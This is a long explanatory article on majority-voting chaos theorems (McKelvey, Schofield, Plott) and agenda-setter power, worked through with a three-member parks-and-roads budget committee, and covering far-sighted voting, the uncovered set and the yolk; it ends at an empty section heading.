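# Chaos theorems, structure-induced equilibrium and the power of those who set the agenda

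## Majority voting on several issues at once

Chaos theorems are results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. They concern groups that use majority voting to settle two or more issues, such as how much to spend on parks and how much on roads. Usually, whatever policy such a group chooses, some majority would prefer another. The political scientists Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved the best-known of these theorems in the late 1970s. McKelvey also concluded that someone who knows how the members will vote, and who picks the proposals and their order, could lead the group to almost any policy, even one that all the members would exchange for another.

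Real legislatures do not seem to wander like that, and much later work tries to explain why. Kenneth Shepsle pointed to rules that keep most proposals from reaching a vote. William Riker thought that skilled politicians exploit the instability, and he coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by changing what the choice is about. The subject also applies to AI companies' recent efforts to ask members of the public how their systems should behave, since whoever writes the questions helps set the agenda.

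### Three voters and no winner

Suppose a town can afford one new building, and a council of three has to pick it. Their rankings are as follows.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | pool | library | theatre |
| Middle | library | theatre | pool |
| Worst | theatre | pool | library |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the pool to the library, and voters 1 and 2 prefer the library to the theatre. But voters 2 and 3 prefer the theatre to the pool, so each project loses to one of the others. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in eighteenth-century France. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are not, because a different pair of voters makes up the majority each time.

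The council must still choose a building. Duncan Black, who began the formal study of committees in the 1940s, described how they usually proceed: one member makes a motion, another moves an amendment, the two go to a vote, and the winner faces the next proposal. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, traces what follows from that procedure when there is a cycle. The building that the chair holds back for the final vote wins. If the pool faces the library first, the pool wins and then loses to the theatre. If the library faces the theatre first, the library wins and then loses to the pool. If the theatre faces the pool first, the theatre wins and then loses to the library.

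With more than three options, entering late still helps because a late option has fewer rivals to defeat, but Miller shows that coming last is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning. The procedure also conceals the cycle. Three options make three possible pairings, and the council votes on only two of them. The members see two clear majority decisions in a row and don't learn that a majority would have preferred the building they rejected first to the one they chose.

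All this assumes sincere voting, in which each member backs the proposal he or she likes better at every step and ignores the votes to come. If the pool meets the library first and the winner then meets the theatre, voter 1's sincere vote for the pool leads to the theatre, that voter's worst outcome. Voter 1 therefore has reason to vote for the library instead, which would eliminate the pool and then beat the theatre. Far-sighted voting, which the literature calls "sophisticated", takes the later votes into account in this way. It requires knowing how the others rank the options, which is plausible in a small committee and much less so in a large electorate.

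The order of voting does not affect the outcome if people vote sincerely and one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. That option must enter the contest at some point, and it cannot lose from then on.

### One issue is safe

It does exist when the options lie along a single line and the voters' preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three members are setting the change in one budget, and their favourite figures are 1, 3 and 8 million. Their preferences are single-peaked if each member, choosing between two figures on the same side of his or her favourite, prefers the nearer one. Between figures on opposite sides, a member may prefer either. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) takes this definition from Black.

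The median voter is the one in the middle, here the member who wants 3 million. In a vote between 3 and any larger figure, such as 5, the median voter and the member who wants 1 both support 3, because both figures are above 1 and 3 is closer. In a vote between 3 and any smaller figure, the members who want 3 and 8 both support 3. It would still win if the member who wants 8 million wanted 80 instead. The argument works for any odd number of voters, because the median voter plus everyone on one side of the median always makes a majority. Black proved this in 1948.

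The town's three buildings cannot fit this pattern, whatever order they are placed in. When preferences over three options on a line are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but each building is some council member's last choice.

The median voter theorem shows that the median favourite would beat every other figure. But it can win only if somebody proposes it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

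### Two issues are not

Many decisions involve several issues, so the options cannot be arranged along a single line. The spatial model represents each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. Every voter has an ideal point, the policy he or she likes best, and prefers policies nearer that point to more distant ones.

In a simple example, a committee of three decides how much to change the parks and roads budgets, in millions from today's level. The policy (2,2) adds two million to each. Member A wants (0,0), which is no change. Member B wants (6,0), with all the new money going to parks, and member C wants (0,6), with all of it going to roads. The distance between policies (p, r) and (p′, r′) is √((p − p′)² + (r − r′)²). This measure assumes that a million for parks matters as much to a member as a million for roads, and that no member's view of one budget depends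 on the other. The second assumption often fails for real projects, since two public works may be of little value without each other or may make each other redundant. The assumptions keep the arithmetic simple, but the instability does not depend on them, since McKelvey's later theorem covers much more general preferences.

The proposal before the committee is (2,2). It looks like a sensible compromise because it is the average of the three ideal points. The table compares it with three rivals.

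| Policy (parks, roads) | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Who prefers it to (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.47 | |
| (2,0) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.32 | A and B |
| (0,2) | 2.00 | 6.32 | 4.00 | A and C |
| (3,3) | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 | B and C |

Every pair of members prefers some other policy to (2,2). A and B would drop the new road money, A and C would drop the new park money, and B and C would spend more on both. Political scientists call the set of policies that beat a given policy its win set. The win set of (2,2) has three petals, one for each pair, which meet at (2,2) and point in different directions. When policies lie on a single line, all the policies that beat a given policy are on the same side of it.

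The committee could not have settled on a different compromise from (2,2) either, because the core is empty for these three members. The core is the set of policies that no majority would replace. If a policy lies off the straight line through the ideal points of A and B, moving it straight towards that line brings it nearer to both points, so A and B would vote for the move. A policy in the core would therefore have to lie on that line, and by the same reasoning on the line through A and C and on the line through B and C. These lines are the sides of a triangle, so no point lies on all three. Even A's ideal point is not in the core, since B and C both prefer (3,3) to it.

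Charles Plott worked out in 1967 what it takes to avoid this. Miller states the condition for an odd number of voters with different ideal points and distance-based preferences. One voter's ideal point must sit at the centre, and the others must pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. With three voters, the ideal points must therefore lie on a straight line. If A's ideal point were (3,3) instead of (0,0), it would lie midway between B's and C's, and no majority would vote to replace it. If it were (3, 2.9), the core would be empty. Real voters are unlikely to line up that precisely, so the core is normally empty when there are two or more issues.

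An empty core leads to cycles, and the committee has a short one. A and B prefer (2,0) to (2,2). A and C prefer (0,1) to (2,0), because it reduces A's distance from 2 to 1 and C's from 6.32 to 5. B and C prefer (2,2) to (0,1), which completes the cycle. A chair who offered only these three policies could get any one of them by holding it back for the last vote, as with the town's buildings. Here, though, the cycle arises from three people's simple and moderate wishes about two budgets, without anyone having to rig the rankings.

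### Four powers over the agenda

An agenda is the set of proposals or questions that a group faces, together with their order and form. The agenda setter is whoever chooses the agenda, such as a committee chair, a ruling party, or a school board that writes the budget on which residents vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, use "setter" for the author of a budget that voters can only approve or defeat. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, lists three ways to manipulate a committee. Any member can misstate their own preferences, while an agenda setter can also add or delete options and change the order of the votes. Two further powers of an agenda setter are dividing a question and refusing to put it to a vote. It is useful to distinguish these four agenda powers because a person may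 hold one without the others and because different rules restrain them.

Whoever chooses the options can influence the outcome even when there is only one vote. Suppose the committee must either accept a single proposal or stay at today's level, (0,0). If B writes the proposal, B can offer (4,2), and it passes with the votes of B and C. C's distance falls only from 6 to 5.66, but that is enough for C to vote yes. If C writes the proposal, C can offer (2,4), and B and C again vote yes. Each budget differs by two million depending on which of them writes the proposal.

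Choosing the order of the votes gives a chair power only when there are at least three options and majority preferences among them form a cycle. Parliamentary custom often limits this power. Miller points out that under the procedure used in the United States Congress, the last vote is always between some version of the bill and the present policy. A chair there therefore cannot eliminate the present policy early and leave two versions of the bill for the final vote.

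Dividing the question means splitting one proposal into parts and voting on each part separately. If the committee votes on (2,2) as a package against today's level, the package passes 2–1 with the support of B and C. If it votes on parks and roads separately, each half fails 2–1. Only B wants two million more for parks, since C wants no new park money and A wants no new money for anything. Only C wants two million more for roads. The results differ even though the members, their wishes and the total on offer are the same in both cases.

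The effect can run the other way. Kadane (1972), in *On Division of the Question*, collected nine votes from 1967 to 1969 on revised state constitutions in the United States. Five states put the whole revision to voters as one package, and all five packages lost. The other four split theirs into between 3 and 23 parts, 37 in all, and 35 of those passed. His explanation is that most voters mildly favoured reform while a few strongly opposed each change, so a single package drew the combined opposition to all the changes. The sample is small, and each state had its own reasons for bundling or splitting, so the packages that failed may also have been the more ambitious revisions. The pattern does fit the advice state constitutional experts were already giving, which was to submit the controversial parts separately.

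Neither separate votes nor package votes are neutral, and somebody has to choose between them. In an example from Kadane, three measures would each take a dollar from a different one of three voters and give thirty cents to each of the other two. Voted on separately, all three pass 2–1, and every voter loses a dollar, gains sixty cents and ends up forty cents worse off. As a package, the same measures would fail unanimously.

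The agenda setter's last power is to keep a proposal from coming to a vote. If A chairs the committee and can keep the budgets off the agenda, policy stays at (0,0), A's favourite, even though B and C would both vote to change it. Dividing the question would have got A the same result, but only after two recorded votes, whereas refusing to put it leaves no vote for anyone to examine. A setter who prefers the status quo also doesn't need majority preferences to cycle or the votes to be taken in a particular order.

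It is harder to say how far such powers reach in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978) grew out of a large flying club's plan to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine were members and had a chance to shape the agenda. Opinions were strong, and a few hundred possible fleets were still in contention. They concluded that within some range of circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, and that nobody yet knew where the range ended. Its limits are still in dispute, for a three-person committee as much as for a legislature or a company's public consultation on AI, so it remains unclear how much of a result the voters decide and how much the person who wrote the questions does.

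## What McKelvey and Schofield proved

### A balance that small changes destroy

McKelvey's theorem applies whenever the core is empty, so how widely it applies depends on how often a core exists. With two or more issues and an odd number of voters, a core requires Plott's balance, with one voter at the centre and the others in pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. Two voters on opposite sides of a policy never both gain from a change, because any move towards one is a move away from the other. At most one member of each pair will therefore support a given proposal to move away from the centre. The voter at the centre opposes all such proposals, so none wins a majority.

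Plott's more general version applies even when voters do not judge policies by distance. It requires that the directions in which voters would most like to move from the policy pair off into exact opposites.

Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, illustrates how easily the balance fails. He draws five voters, one at the centre and four at the ends of two lines that cross there. If one of the four shifts slightly off the line, the core vanishes. The voter who moved and the voter formerly opposite are now on the same side of a line through the centre, and so is one member of the other pair. Those three form a majority that prefers a small move from the centre towards their side.

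The condition is looser when several voters share the central ideal point. Miller notes that the other ideal points then need not pair off exactly for a core to exist, provided that fewer than half of all the ideal points lie on either side of any line through the centre.

### Any policy can lead to any other

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who prefer policies nearer their ideal points, in a policy space with two or more dimensions. He proved that if the core is empty, then for any two policies x and y there is a finite list of policies, beginning with x and ending with y, in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before it. Since x and y can be any policies, there is also a list from y back to x, so every pair of policies belongs to some majority cycle.

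The final policy can be the agenda setter's ideal point, or one that every voter likes less than the starting point. No voter would support moving directly from the starting point to such a policy, but each vote compares only two consecutive policies on the list, and the majority has different members from one vote to the next.

The proof relies on a property of reflections. In the three-member committee, suppose the current policy is reflected across the line through the ideal points of B and C. Every point on that line is as far from the policy as from its mirror image, so B and C are indifferent between the two. Any proposal on the straight path between them is closer to both members' ideal points than the current policy is, so both will vote for it. A chair can therefore move the policy across the line to a point just short of its mirror image.

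The same move works in larger groups. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online introduction to the theorem, gives an example with five voters. A line runs through two voters' ideal points, with the current policy on one side and a third voter's ideal point on the other. All three voters support a proposal that is directly across the line from the current policy but closer to the line.

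Such moves can lead outwards without limit. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, give an argument for this that is easy to follow when applied to the committee. The lines through AB, AC and BC form a triangle, and we can choose a central point inside it. Any policy is on the same side of at least one of these lines as the central point is. The policy's mirror image in that line is further from the central point than the policy is, and so is a proposal just short of the image.

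If the central point is the one equally far from all three sides, about (1.76, 1.76), a chair who chooses the right line can raise the policy's squared distance from it by roughly 12 or more at every vote, so these gains do not dwindle. After enough votes, the policy is so far away that every member prefers the chair's target, whatever it is. The chair then proposes the target, and it wins.

In *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Palfrey (2005) stresses that the proof is constructive. McKelvey showed that a suitable sequence exists by giving a recipe that an agenda setter could follow.

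### Four votes to a budget that nobody wants

The committee can follow that recipe in four votes. Suppose a nonvoting chair starts from (2,2) and the members vote sincerely. The table gives squared distances, which rank policies in the same order as distances and avoid square roots.

| Policy (parks, roads) | Squared distance from A | Squared distance from B | Squared distance from C | Who prefers it to the policy above |
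|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 8.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | |
| (3.9,3.9) | 30.42 | 19.62 | 19.62 | B and C |
| (3.9,−3.8) | 29.65 | 18.85 | 111.25 | A and B |
| (−3.8,−3.8) | 28.88 | 110.48 | 110.48 | A and C |
| (9.7,9.7) | 188.18 | 107.78 | 107.78 | B and C |

Reflecting (2,2) in the line through B and C gives (4,4), so the chair proposes (3.9,3.9). The line through A and B is the horizontal axis, where road spending does not change. Reflecting (3.9,3.9) in it gives (3.9,−3.9), and the chair proposes (3.9,−3.8), which cuts the roads budget by 3.8 million. The chair then uses a reflection in the line through A and C to cut the parks budget by the same amount, proposing (−3.8,−3.8). Reflecting that point in the line through B and C gives (9.8,9.8), and the last proposal is just short of it.

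The committee has now agreed to 19.4 million of new spending, although no member wanted more than 6 million. All three like the result less than (2,2), yet A was on the winning side twice, and B and C three times each. Every vote moved the outcome slightly nearer to what the two winners wanted and much further from what the loser wanted. The second vote reduced the squared distance between the outcome and B's ideal point by 0.77, and the third increased it by more than 91.

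The chair could continue. The proposals (9.7,−9.6), (−9.6,−9.6) and (15.5,15.5) would also pass in turn, and every further round of three votes could add 5.8 million to each budget.

A chair who simply wants their preferred policy would use the method differently. Suppose B is the chair and wants (6,0), all the new money for parks. That proposal loses a direct vote against (2,2) because A and C oppose it. But after the first two votes in the table, the policy is (3.9,−3.8), which cuts roads so much that C prefers (6,0). The change lowers C's squared distance from 111.25 to 72, so B and C pass it. B gets the policy B wanted in three votes, each decided by a majority voting sincerely.

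### Beyond distance

Voters might not care equally about parks and roads, and they might not judge policies by distance at all. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, replaced the distance assumption with two much weaker ones. Each voter's liking for a policy must vary continuously, without jumping when the policy changes slightly. And no two voters may have identical preferences throughout any neighbourhood of policies. The second condition is needed because like-minded voters can form a fixed majority. If B and C agreed about everything, their shared favourite would be the core of the three-member committee.

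Under these assumptions, a majority path leads from almost any policy to almost any other, even to one that every voter likes less than some alternative. The cycle can stop short of the whole space only if preferences satisfy extremely restrictive conditions all along the cycle's boundary. McKelvey's result also covers other voting rules, such as weighted voting without ties, as long as exactly one camp has the power to decide whenever the voters divide into two.

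He drew a consequence for theorists as well as for chairs. Treating all the policies in a cycle as tied, and then choosing among them some other way, rules out almost nothing when almost every conceivable policy belongs to the same cycle. That approach is reasonable if the cycle contains three buildings.

Finding a path for less regular preferences is harder than drawing mirror images. *Constructing Majority Paths Between Arbitrary Points* describes a computational method for finding one. With at least three issues, the search splits into a series of smaller problems, each covering only a limited number of steps ahead, that standard optimisation methods could solve. The method still requires a full description of every voter's preferences.

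### Schofield's small steps

Schofield's 1978 theorem concerns paths along which policy changes continuously, unlike the paths in McKelvey's theorem. Schofield assumed smooth preferences, with no kinks or jumps. Miller points out that people often mistake this theorem for McKelvey's.

The first of the four votes shows the difference. If the chair moved the policy gradually from (2,2) towards (3.9,3.9), B and C would support the change only as far as (3,3), which is on the line between their ideal points. Any further increase would move the policy away from both ideal points. B and C accept (3.9,3.9) only because the chair asks them to compare it with (2,2) rather than (3,3). McKelvey's path has to jump over such lines. With two issues, a continuous path essentially stays within the set of policies from which no change would suit everybody, which for this committee is the triangle.

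Inside the triangle, small changes can still form a cycle. From (2,2), A and B would vote to take 0.1 million from roads, giving (2,1.9). A and C would then vote to take 0.1 million from parks, giving (1.9,1.9). B and C would then vote to put both amounts back, returning to (2,2). The same happens with steps of 0.01 million or any smaller size. This is a local cycle, and it can occur without anybody making an extreme proposal.

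Local cycles and Plott's condition are closely related. In a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Matthews (1978) studied the directions in which a group might shift its present policy. He showed that if every direction loses to some other direction, there are cycles close to that policy. A direction can be unbeaten only if the voters' preferences at that policy satisfy strict conditions of pairwise symmetry.

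How common this instability is depends on the number of issues. *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield, 1983) gives thresholds for that number when preferences are smooth. The thresholds hold for "almost all" combinations of preferences, and the only exceptions are as easily upset as Plott's exact balance.

| What happens | Issues needed, odd number of voters | Issues needed, even number of voters |
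|---|---|---|
| The core is almost always empty | 2 | 3 |
| Cycles occur in every part of the policy space | 3 | 4 |
| A majority path joins any two policies | 4 | 5 |

With one issue fewer than the last row requires, the policy space divides into a finite number of regions, and majority paths connect any two policies within a region. That row requires more issues than McKelvey's theorem because Schofield's paths cannot jump. If jumps are possible and the core is empty, two issues are enough to connect any two policies in the whole space.

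An even-sized group needs one more issue to lose its core because a tie leaves the policy in place. Suppose a fourth member, D, joins the committee and wants (6,6). Any change now needs three votes. The policy (3,3) lies on the line between A and D and on the line between B and C, so any change can please at most one member of each pair. That gives it at most two votes, so (3,3) is in the core. If D wanted (5,6) instead, the two lines would still cross, at about (2.7,3.3), and that point would be the core. A small change in preferences therefore moves this core a little, but it would destroy a core in the three-member committee. With a third issue, the two lines are in three-dimensional space and usually don't cross, so there is usually no core.

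A committee of four is a particularly favourable case. In larger even groups with two issues, some arrangements of ideal points have a core that survives small changes, but others have none. *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (Schofield 1984) gave a sufficient condition for ruling out local cycles that does not depend on how preferences are arranged. The number of issues must be at least two less than the Nakamura number, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. The coalitions AB, AC and BC have no common member, so the three-member committee has a Nakamura number of 3, and the condition guarantees that there are no local cycles only when there is one issue. With four members and three votes needed, the Nakamura number is 4, and the condition guarantees this for two issues as well.

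### The error that Banks found

Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that Schofield and McKelvey had used incorrect arguments to find the critical numbers of issues for an empty core, and worked out what their method implied. According to Saari, Schofield and McKelvey had calculated the dimension for a mathematical object that was not quite the core. The mistake mattered most for rules that require more than a simple majority.

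Saari then found the exact values by another route. Suppose a proposal needs q votes out of n. A core located at some voter's ideal point can survive small changes in preferences if and only if the number of issues is no more than 2q − n. Under simple majority rule, 2q − n is 1 when n is odd and 2 when n is even, so a robust core is possible with at most one issue in an odd group and two in an even group. The old thresholds of 2 and 3 are therefore correct. McKelvey's 1976 theorem is unaffected, because it assumes an empty core regardless of how many issues it takes to produce one.

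If q voters support the present policy, the n − q who oppose it must win over 2q − n of them to change it. In an odd group under simple majority rule, one defector is enough. Saari suggests that each defector needs roughly one separate issue as a reason to switch, and he uses papal elections as an example. Election by a simple majority of the cardinals had sometimes produced a pope and a rival pope, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council adopted the two-thirds rule. Opponents would then have had to win over half of a pope's original supporters.

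A core can exist and still be hard to reach. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, describe four voters choosing among five options, with three votes needed for any change. Four of the options form a cycle. The fifth is stable because none of them beats it, but it only ties with each of them. A group that starts in the cycle therefore never adopts the stable option.

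In spatial voting, however, majority votes can lead to the core from any policy under certain conditions. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, studied groups with an even number of members, at least four, who have distance-based preferences. They assumed a single core policy that is in the interior of the policy space and is nobody's ideal point. Some policies do not lose directly to the core policy, but they proved that a finite chain of sincere majority votes leads to it from every policy.

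In the four-member committee where D wants (6,6), a vote between (3,2) and the core policy (3,3) ends in a 2–2 tie. But A, C and D would vote to replace (3,2) with (2.5,2.5), and B, C and D would then vote to replace that with (3,3). The agenda setter's skill is useful here too, but the chain of votes leads to a policy that no majority wants to leave.

### From a theorem to a power

McKelvey's mathematics concerns which policies majorities prefer to which others. The conclusion that an agenda setter can dictate the outcome also requires several assumptions about people and procedure. Feld and colleagues list most of these assumptions and credit McKelvey with recognising most of those listed in his 1976 work, though he did not explore them.

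The voters must vote sincerely at every step, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) note in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*. Any member who foresaw all four votes would have a reason to vote differently. Voters must also respond to very small differences. The first proposal brings B and C less than 1 per cent closer to what they want, and a member who thought that gain was too small to bother with would stop the sequence at the first vote.

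The setter must also know everyone's preferences accurately. The proposal (3.9,3.9) passes because C wants 6 million for roads. If C wanted 5.9 million, C would be indifferent, and if C wanted 5.8 million, the proposal would fail. The chair could allow for such mistakes by proposing (3.5,3.5), which C would support as long as C wanted more than 5.5 million. But that proposal is less far out, so this caution increases the number of votes needed. McKelvey's theorem guarantees that this number is finite but sets no upper limit on it.

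The result also depends on the freedom to propose anything, in any order and any number of times. The four-vote path includes cuts of 3.8 million, which the town may be unable to make, followed by an increase of 13.5 million in each budget. It also requires today's budgets, (0,0), to drop out early, because (9.7,9.7) would lose to them unanimously in the final vote. Rules that block proposals or fix their order remove some of this freedom, even when voters are naive.

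The chair's plan works only if no one else can make proposals. Otherwise, after the first vote, any member could move (3,3), which all three prefer to (3.9,3.9), and the plan would fail. A rival proposer wouldn't need to understand the plan to upset it. They would only need to notice an improvement that others would support, and there is one for every policy on the path.

The setter must also be able to decide when voting ends. The empty core that lets the setter lead the group to a chosen policy also leaves every outcome, including that one, open to defeat by a majority. For example, B can steer the committee to (6,0), but A and C would both vote to return to (2,2) if they had the chance.

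These premises are less far-fetched in some settings than in others. The chair of a small committee may know the members well and have sole control over the order of business. An official who writes one ballot question for thousands of strangers knows much less about their preferences and can usually put only one vote to them. Such an official may have considerable power over the result, but not through McKelvey's long chains of votes.

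The word "chaos" has encouraged a stronger reading of the theorems. Fiorina and Shepsle reported in 1980 that some scholars had already inferred from them that "anything can happen" in politics, and that these scholars feared a science of politics was impossible. Fiorina and Shepsle thought the alarm was exaggerated. Grofman likewise denies that McKelvey's result means agenda setters can bring about virtually any outcome they like.

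McKelvey proved that a chain of votes exists between any two policies. He did not estimate how likely the chain is, or show that a group left to itself would follow it. Most possible proposals may never occur to anyone, and those that do may come from people who want a moderate compromise. A town council with an empty core can adopt a budget and keep it for years because no one entitled to reopen the question wants to.

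## How far-sighted voters and the spread of preferences limit the agenda setter

The chair could lead the committee to (9.7,9.7) only because members looked no further than the current vote and there was room for very large swings in policy. Far-sighted members can refuse the first step, and the spread of members' ideal points limits how far any one step can go, though neither limit holds under every procedure.

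### The same agenda with far-sighted members

Suppose the chair announces the whole agenda in advance, and the members know how the others rank the five policies on it. The first vote is between (2,2) and (3.9,3.9). The winner of each vote then faces the next proposal, in the order (3.9,−3.8), (−3.8,−3.8), (9.7,9.7). The members can work backward from the last vote to see where each earlier choice would lead.

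| Vote | New proposal | Where adopting it would lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | (9.7,9.7) | (9.7,9.7) | Beats only (−3.8,−3.8) |
| Third | (−3.8,−3.8) | (9.7,9.7) | Loses to whatever has survived |
| Second | (3.9,−3.8) | (3.9,−3.8) | Beats (3.9,3.9) but loses to (2,2) |
| First | (3.9,3.9) | (3.9,−3.8) | Loses to (2,2) |

The fourth vote is the last, so everyone votes sincerely in it. Of the policies that could reach that vote, only (−3.8,−3.8) would lose to (9.7,9.7). Choosing (−3.8,−3.8) in the third vote therefore means ending up at (9.7,9.7), which a majority likes less than any of the three possible alternatives to (−3.8,−3.8). A, for example, prefers (−3.8,−3.8) to (3.9,−3.8) but would vote against it to avoid the huge budget at (9.7,9.7).

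The second proposal, (3.9,−3.8), would thus survive to the end if the committee adopted it. A and B would vote for it against (3.9,3.9), but A and C would vote against it if the current policy were still (2,2). The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between (2,2) and (3.9,−3.8). C likes (3.9,3.9) slightly better than (2,2), but adopting it would lead to a cut of 3.8 million in roads, so C votes with A to keep (2,2). The three later proposals then fail as well, and the policy stays at (2,2).

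The chair's mistake was to use an agenda designed for sincere voters. Suppose B is in the chair again, wants (6,0), and announces two proposals, (5.7,0.3) and then (2,−1.9). If (2,2) survives the first vote, A and B will replace it with (2,−1.9). If (5.7,0.3) survives, B and C will keep it. C's squared distance is 20 from (2,2), 65.0 from (5.7,0.3) and 66.4 from (2,−1.9). Because (2,2) would lose the second vote, C votes for nearly six million of new park spending to avoid a cut in roads, and the outcome is about 0.4 million from B's ideal.

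### Which policies a fixed agenda can reach

B could not have got exactly (6,0) with any such agenda, because (2,2) covers it. One policy covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every policy that beats it also beats the other. Here A and C prefer (2,2) to (6,0). B always votes for (6,0), so (6,0) can beat a third policy only if A or C likes that policy even less. The third policy would have to be more than 6 from A's ideal point at (0,0) or more than 8.49 from C's at (0,6). Every policy that beats (2,2) lies within 5.66 of A's ideal point and 8.25 of C's, so it also beats (6,0).

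Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that this test holds in general. If the chair fixes the agenda in advance and the members are far-sighted, the chair can reach every policy that the starting policy does not cover, and no others. The chair can reach such a policy as B did, by putting it first and following it with a threat that beats the starting policy but loses to the desired one.

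A covered policy such as (6,0) fails because the members have a safe alternative. A majority prefers (2,2), and (2,2) would survive any later vote that (6,0) would survive, so that majority need only keep (2,2).

The uncovered set consists of the policies that no other policy covers, that is, those that beat every other policy either directly or through one intermediate policy. Nicholas Miller introduced the idea in 1980 as a guide to the outcomes of far-sighted voting. The safe-alternative argument applies to any two policies on the agenda, so no other policy on the agenda covers the winner. *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld 1992) notes that the possible winners form a smaller set within the uncovered set, called the Banks set.

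A chair can still leave a covering policy off the agenda, and the outcome may then lie outside the uncovered set of the whole policy space. This is harder when others can make proposals. According to Feld and colleagues, McKelvey showed in 1986 that several processes in which people compete to make proposals end inside the uncovered set.

All of this assumes that the winner of each vote goes on to meet the next proposal. Some legislatures instead use the successive procedure, in which they vote on proposals one at a time and stop at the first that passes. Ali and colleagues point out that a fixed agenda then lets the chair obtain any policy that a chain of majority preferences connects to the starting point, even if the members are far-sighted. The chair does this by proposing the policies in the chain in reverse order.

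For the committee, that means proposing (9.7,9.7) first, then (−3.8,−3.8), then (3.9,−3.8) and finally (3.9,3.9), with (2,2) remaining if all four fail. The last proposal would pass, since B and C prefer it to (2,2). Expecting that, A and B would accept (3.9,−3.8) one vote earlier. A and C would therefore accept (−3.8,−3.8) in the vote before that, so B and C accept (9.7,9.7) in the first vote.

Members who only compared each proposal with (2,2) would have rejected the first three and ended at (3.9,3.9). In this example, the harm comes from looking ahead. All three members would be better off keeping a promise to reject every proposal, but B and C would want to break it once (3.9,3.9) came up.

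So how much far-sighted voting limits the agenda setter depends a good deal on the form of the agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that agendas in the United States Congress often do not follow the pattern the theory assumes, and that when agendas can take any form parliamentary practice allows, they have more influence over outcomes, even if members vote strategically.

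### How far one vote can move policy

McKelvey's theorem distinguishes only between groups with a core and groups without one. The size of the yolk measures how far a group is from having a core. A median line is a line with at most half the ideal points on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If there is a core, all the median lines pass through it and the yolk shrinks to a single point.

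Grofman and Feld show that with three voters, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of the voters' ideal points. For the committee, its centre is about (1.76, 1.76) and its radius is about 1.76.

A proposal can beat the current policy only if it stops short of that policy's mirror image in one of the median lines. Every median line touches the yolk, so none passes more than one radius from the yolk's centre. The chair moves policy furthest out by taking it from one side of the centre across a median line on the other side, which adds at most two radii to its distance from the centre. For the committee, one vote can therefore increase that distance by at most about 3.5.

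The starting policy (2,2) is 0.3 from the centre, and (9.7,9.7) is 11.2 from the centre. After three votes the policy can be at most 10.9 from the centre, so no chair could have reached (9.7,9.7) in fewer than the four votes used here, whatever the proposals.

The yolk also limits what a fixed agenda can do when members are far-sighted and each winner meets the next proposal. A policy covers any other policy that is more than four yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than it is. The whole uncovered set therefore lies within four radii of the centre. For the committee, that distance is about 7.0, so (9.7,9.7) is well outside. Policies within that distance can still be covered. B's ideal point, for example, is 4.6 from the centre, but (2,2) covers it.

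Moving towards the centre is much easier. Feld and colleagues prove that a chair can move from any policy outside the yolk to some policy inside it in a single vote. If the current policy is more than two yolk radii from the centre, one vote is enough to reach the centre. Any policy closer to the centre than the current one is at most two votes away, whether members vote sincerely or look ahead. The committee needed four votes to reach (9.7,9.7), but could move from there to (1.76,1.76) in one unanimous vote.

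Outward moves also become harder as policy gets further from the centre. Most outward directions contain no winning proposal, and the rest require a swing across to the other side. The committee's second and third votes each moved policy by 7.7, and the fourth moved it by 19.1. A rule or custom against large changes would have stopped this.

Feld and colleagues work out an example in which the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may differ from the current policy by more than 6. When the current policy is 2 from the yolk's centre, the chair can gain the full two radii in one vote. The maximum gain falls to about 0.6 at a distance of 10 and to 0.2 at 30.

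Because the yolk changes gradually, the disappearance of the core also matters less than it might seem. If A's ideal point were (3,2.9), just off the balance that gives a core, McKelvey's theorem would apply in full, but the radius of the yolk would be only about 0.035. Each vote could then move policy outwards by at most 0.07, and a chair would need more than a hundred votes to move it from (2,2) to (9.7,9.7).

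How much this matters for larger groups depends on whether their yolks are usually small. Grofman and Feld draw nine voters evenly spaced around a circle, and the yolk is a small disc in the middle. Extending their example to other numbers of voters gives a yolk whose radius is 50 per cent of the circle's with three voters, 31 per cent with five, 17 per cent with nine and less than 2 per cent with 101. Feld and colleagues thought that, more generally, the yolk probably shrinks as a group adds members.

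Having many voters does not guarantee a small yolk. If 303 voters formed three tight blocs of 101 around the ideal points of A, B and C, the yolk would be about as large as it is for the committee. The yolk shrinks when there are also voters with positions between those points. A legislature with three disciplined parties, none of which has a majority, may behave more like the committee than like a large electorate with widely spread preferences.

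Shepsle and Weingast thought that far-sighted voting constrained a chair only loosely, and that the chair could typically still get a policy at or near the chair's own ideal. B's success with (5.7,0.3) supports this view. But as Feld and colleagues observe, Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters, and far-sighted voting would usually constrain the chair much more in a larger group.

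### A setter who does not announce the agenda

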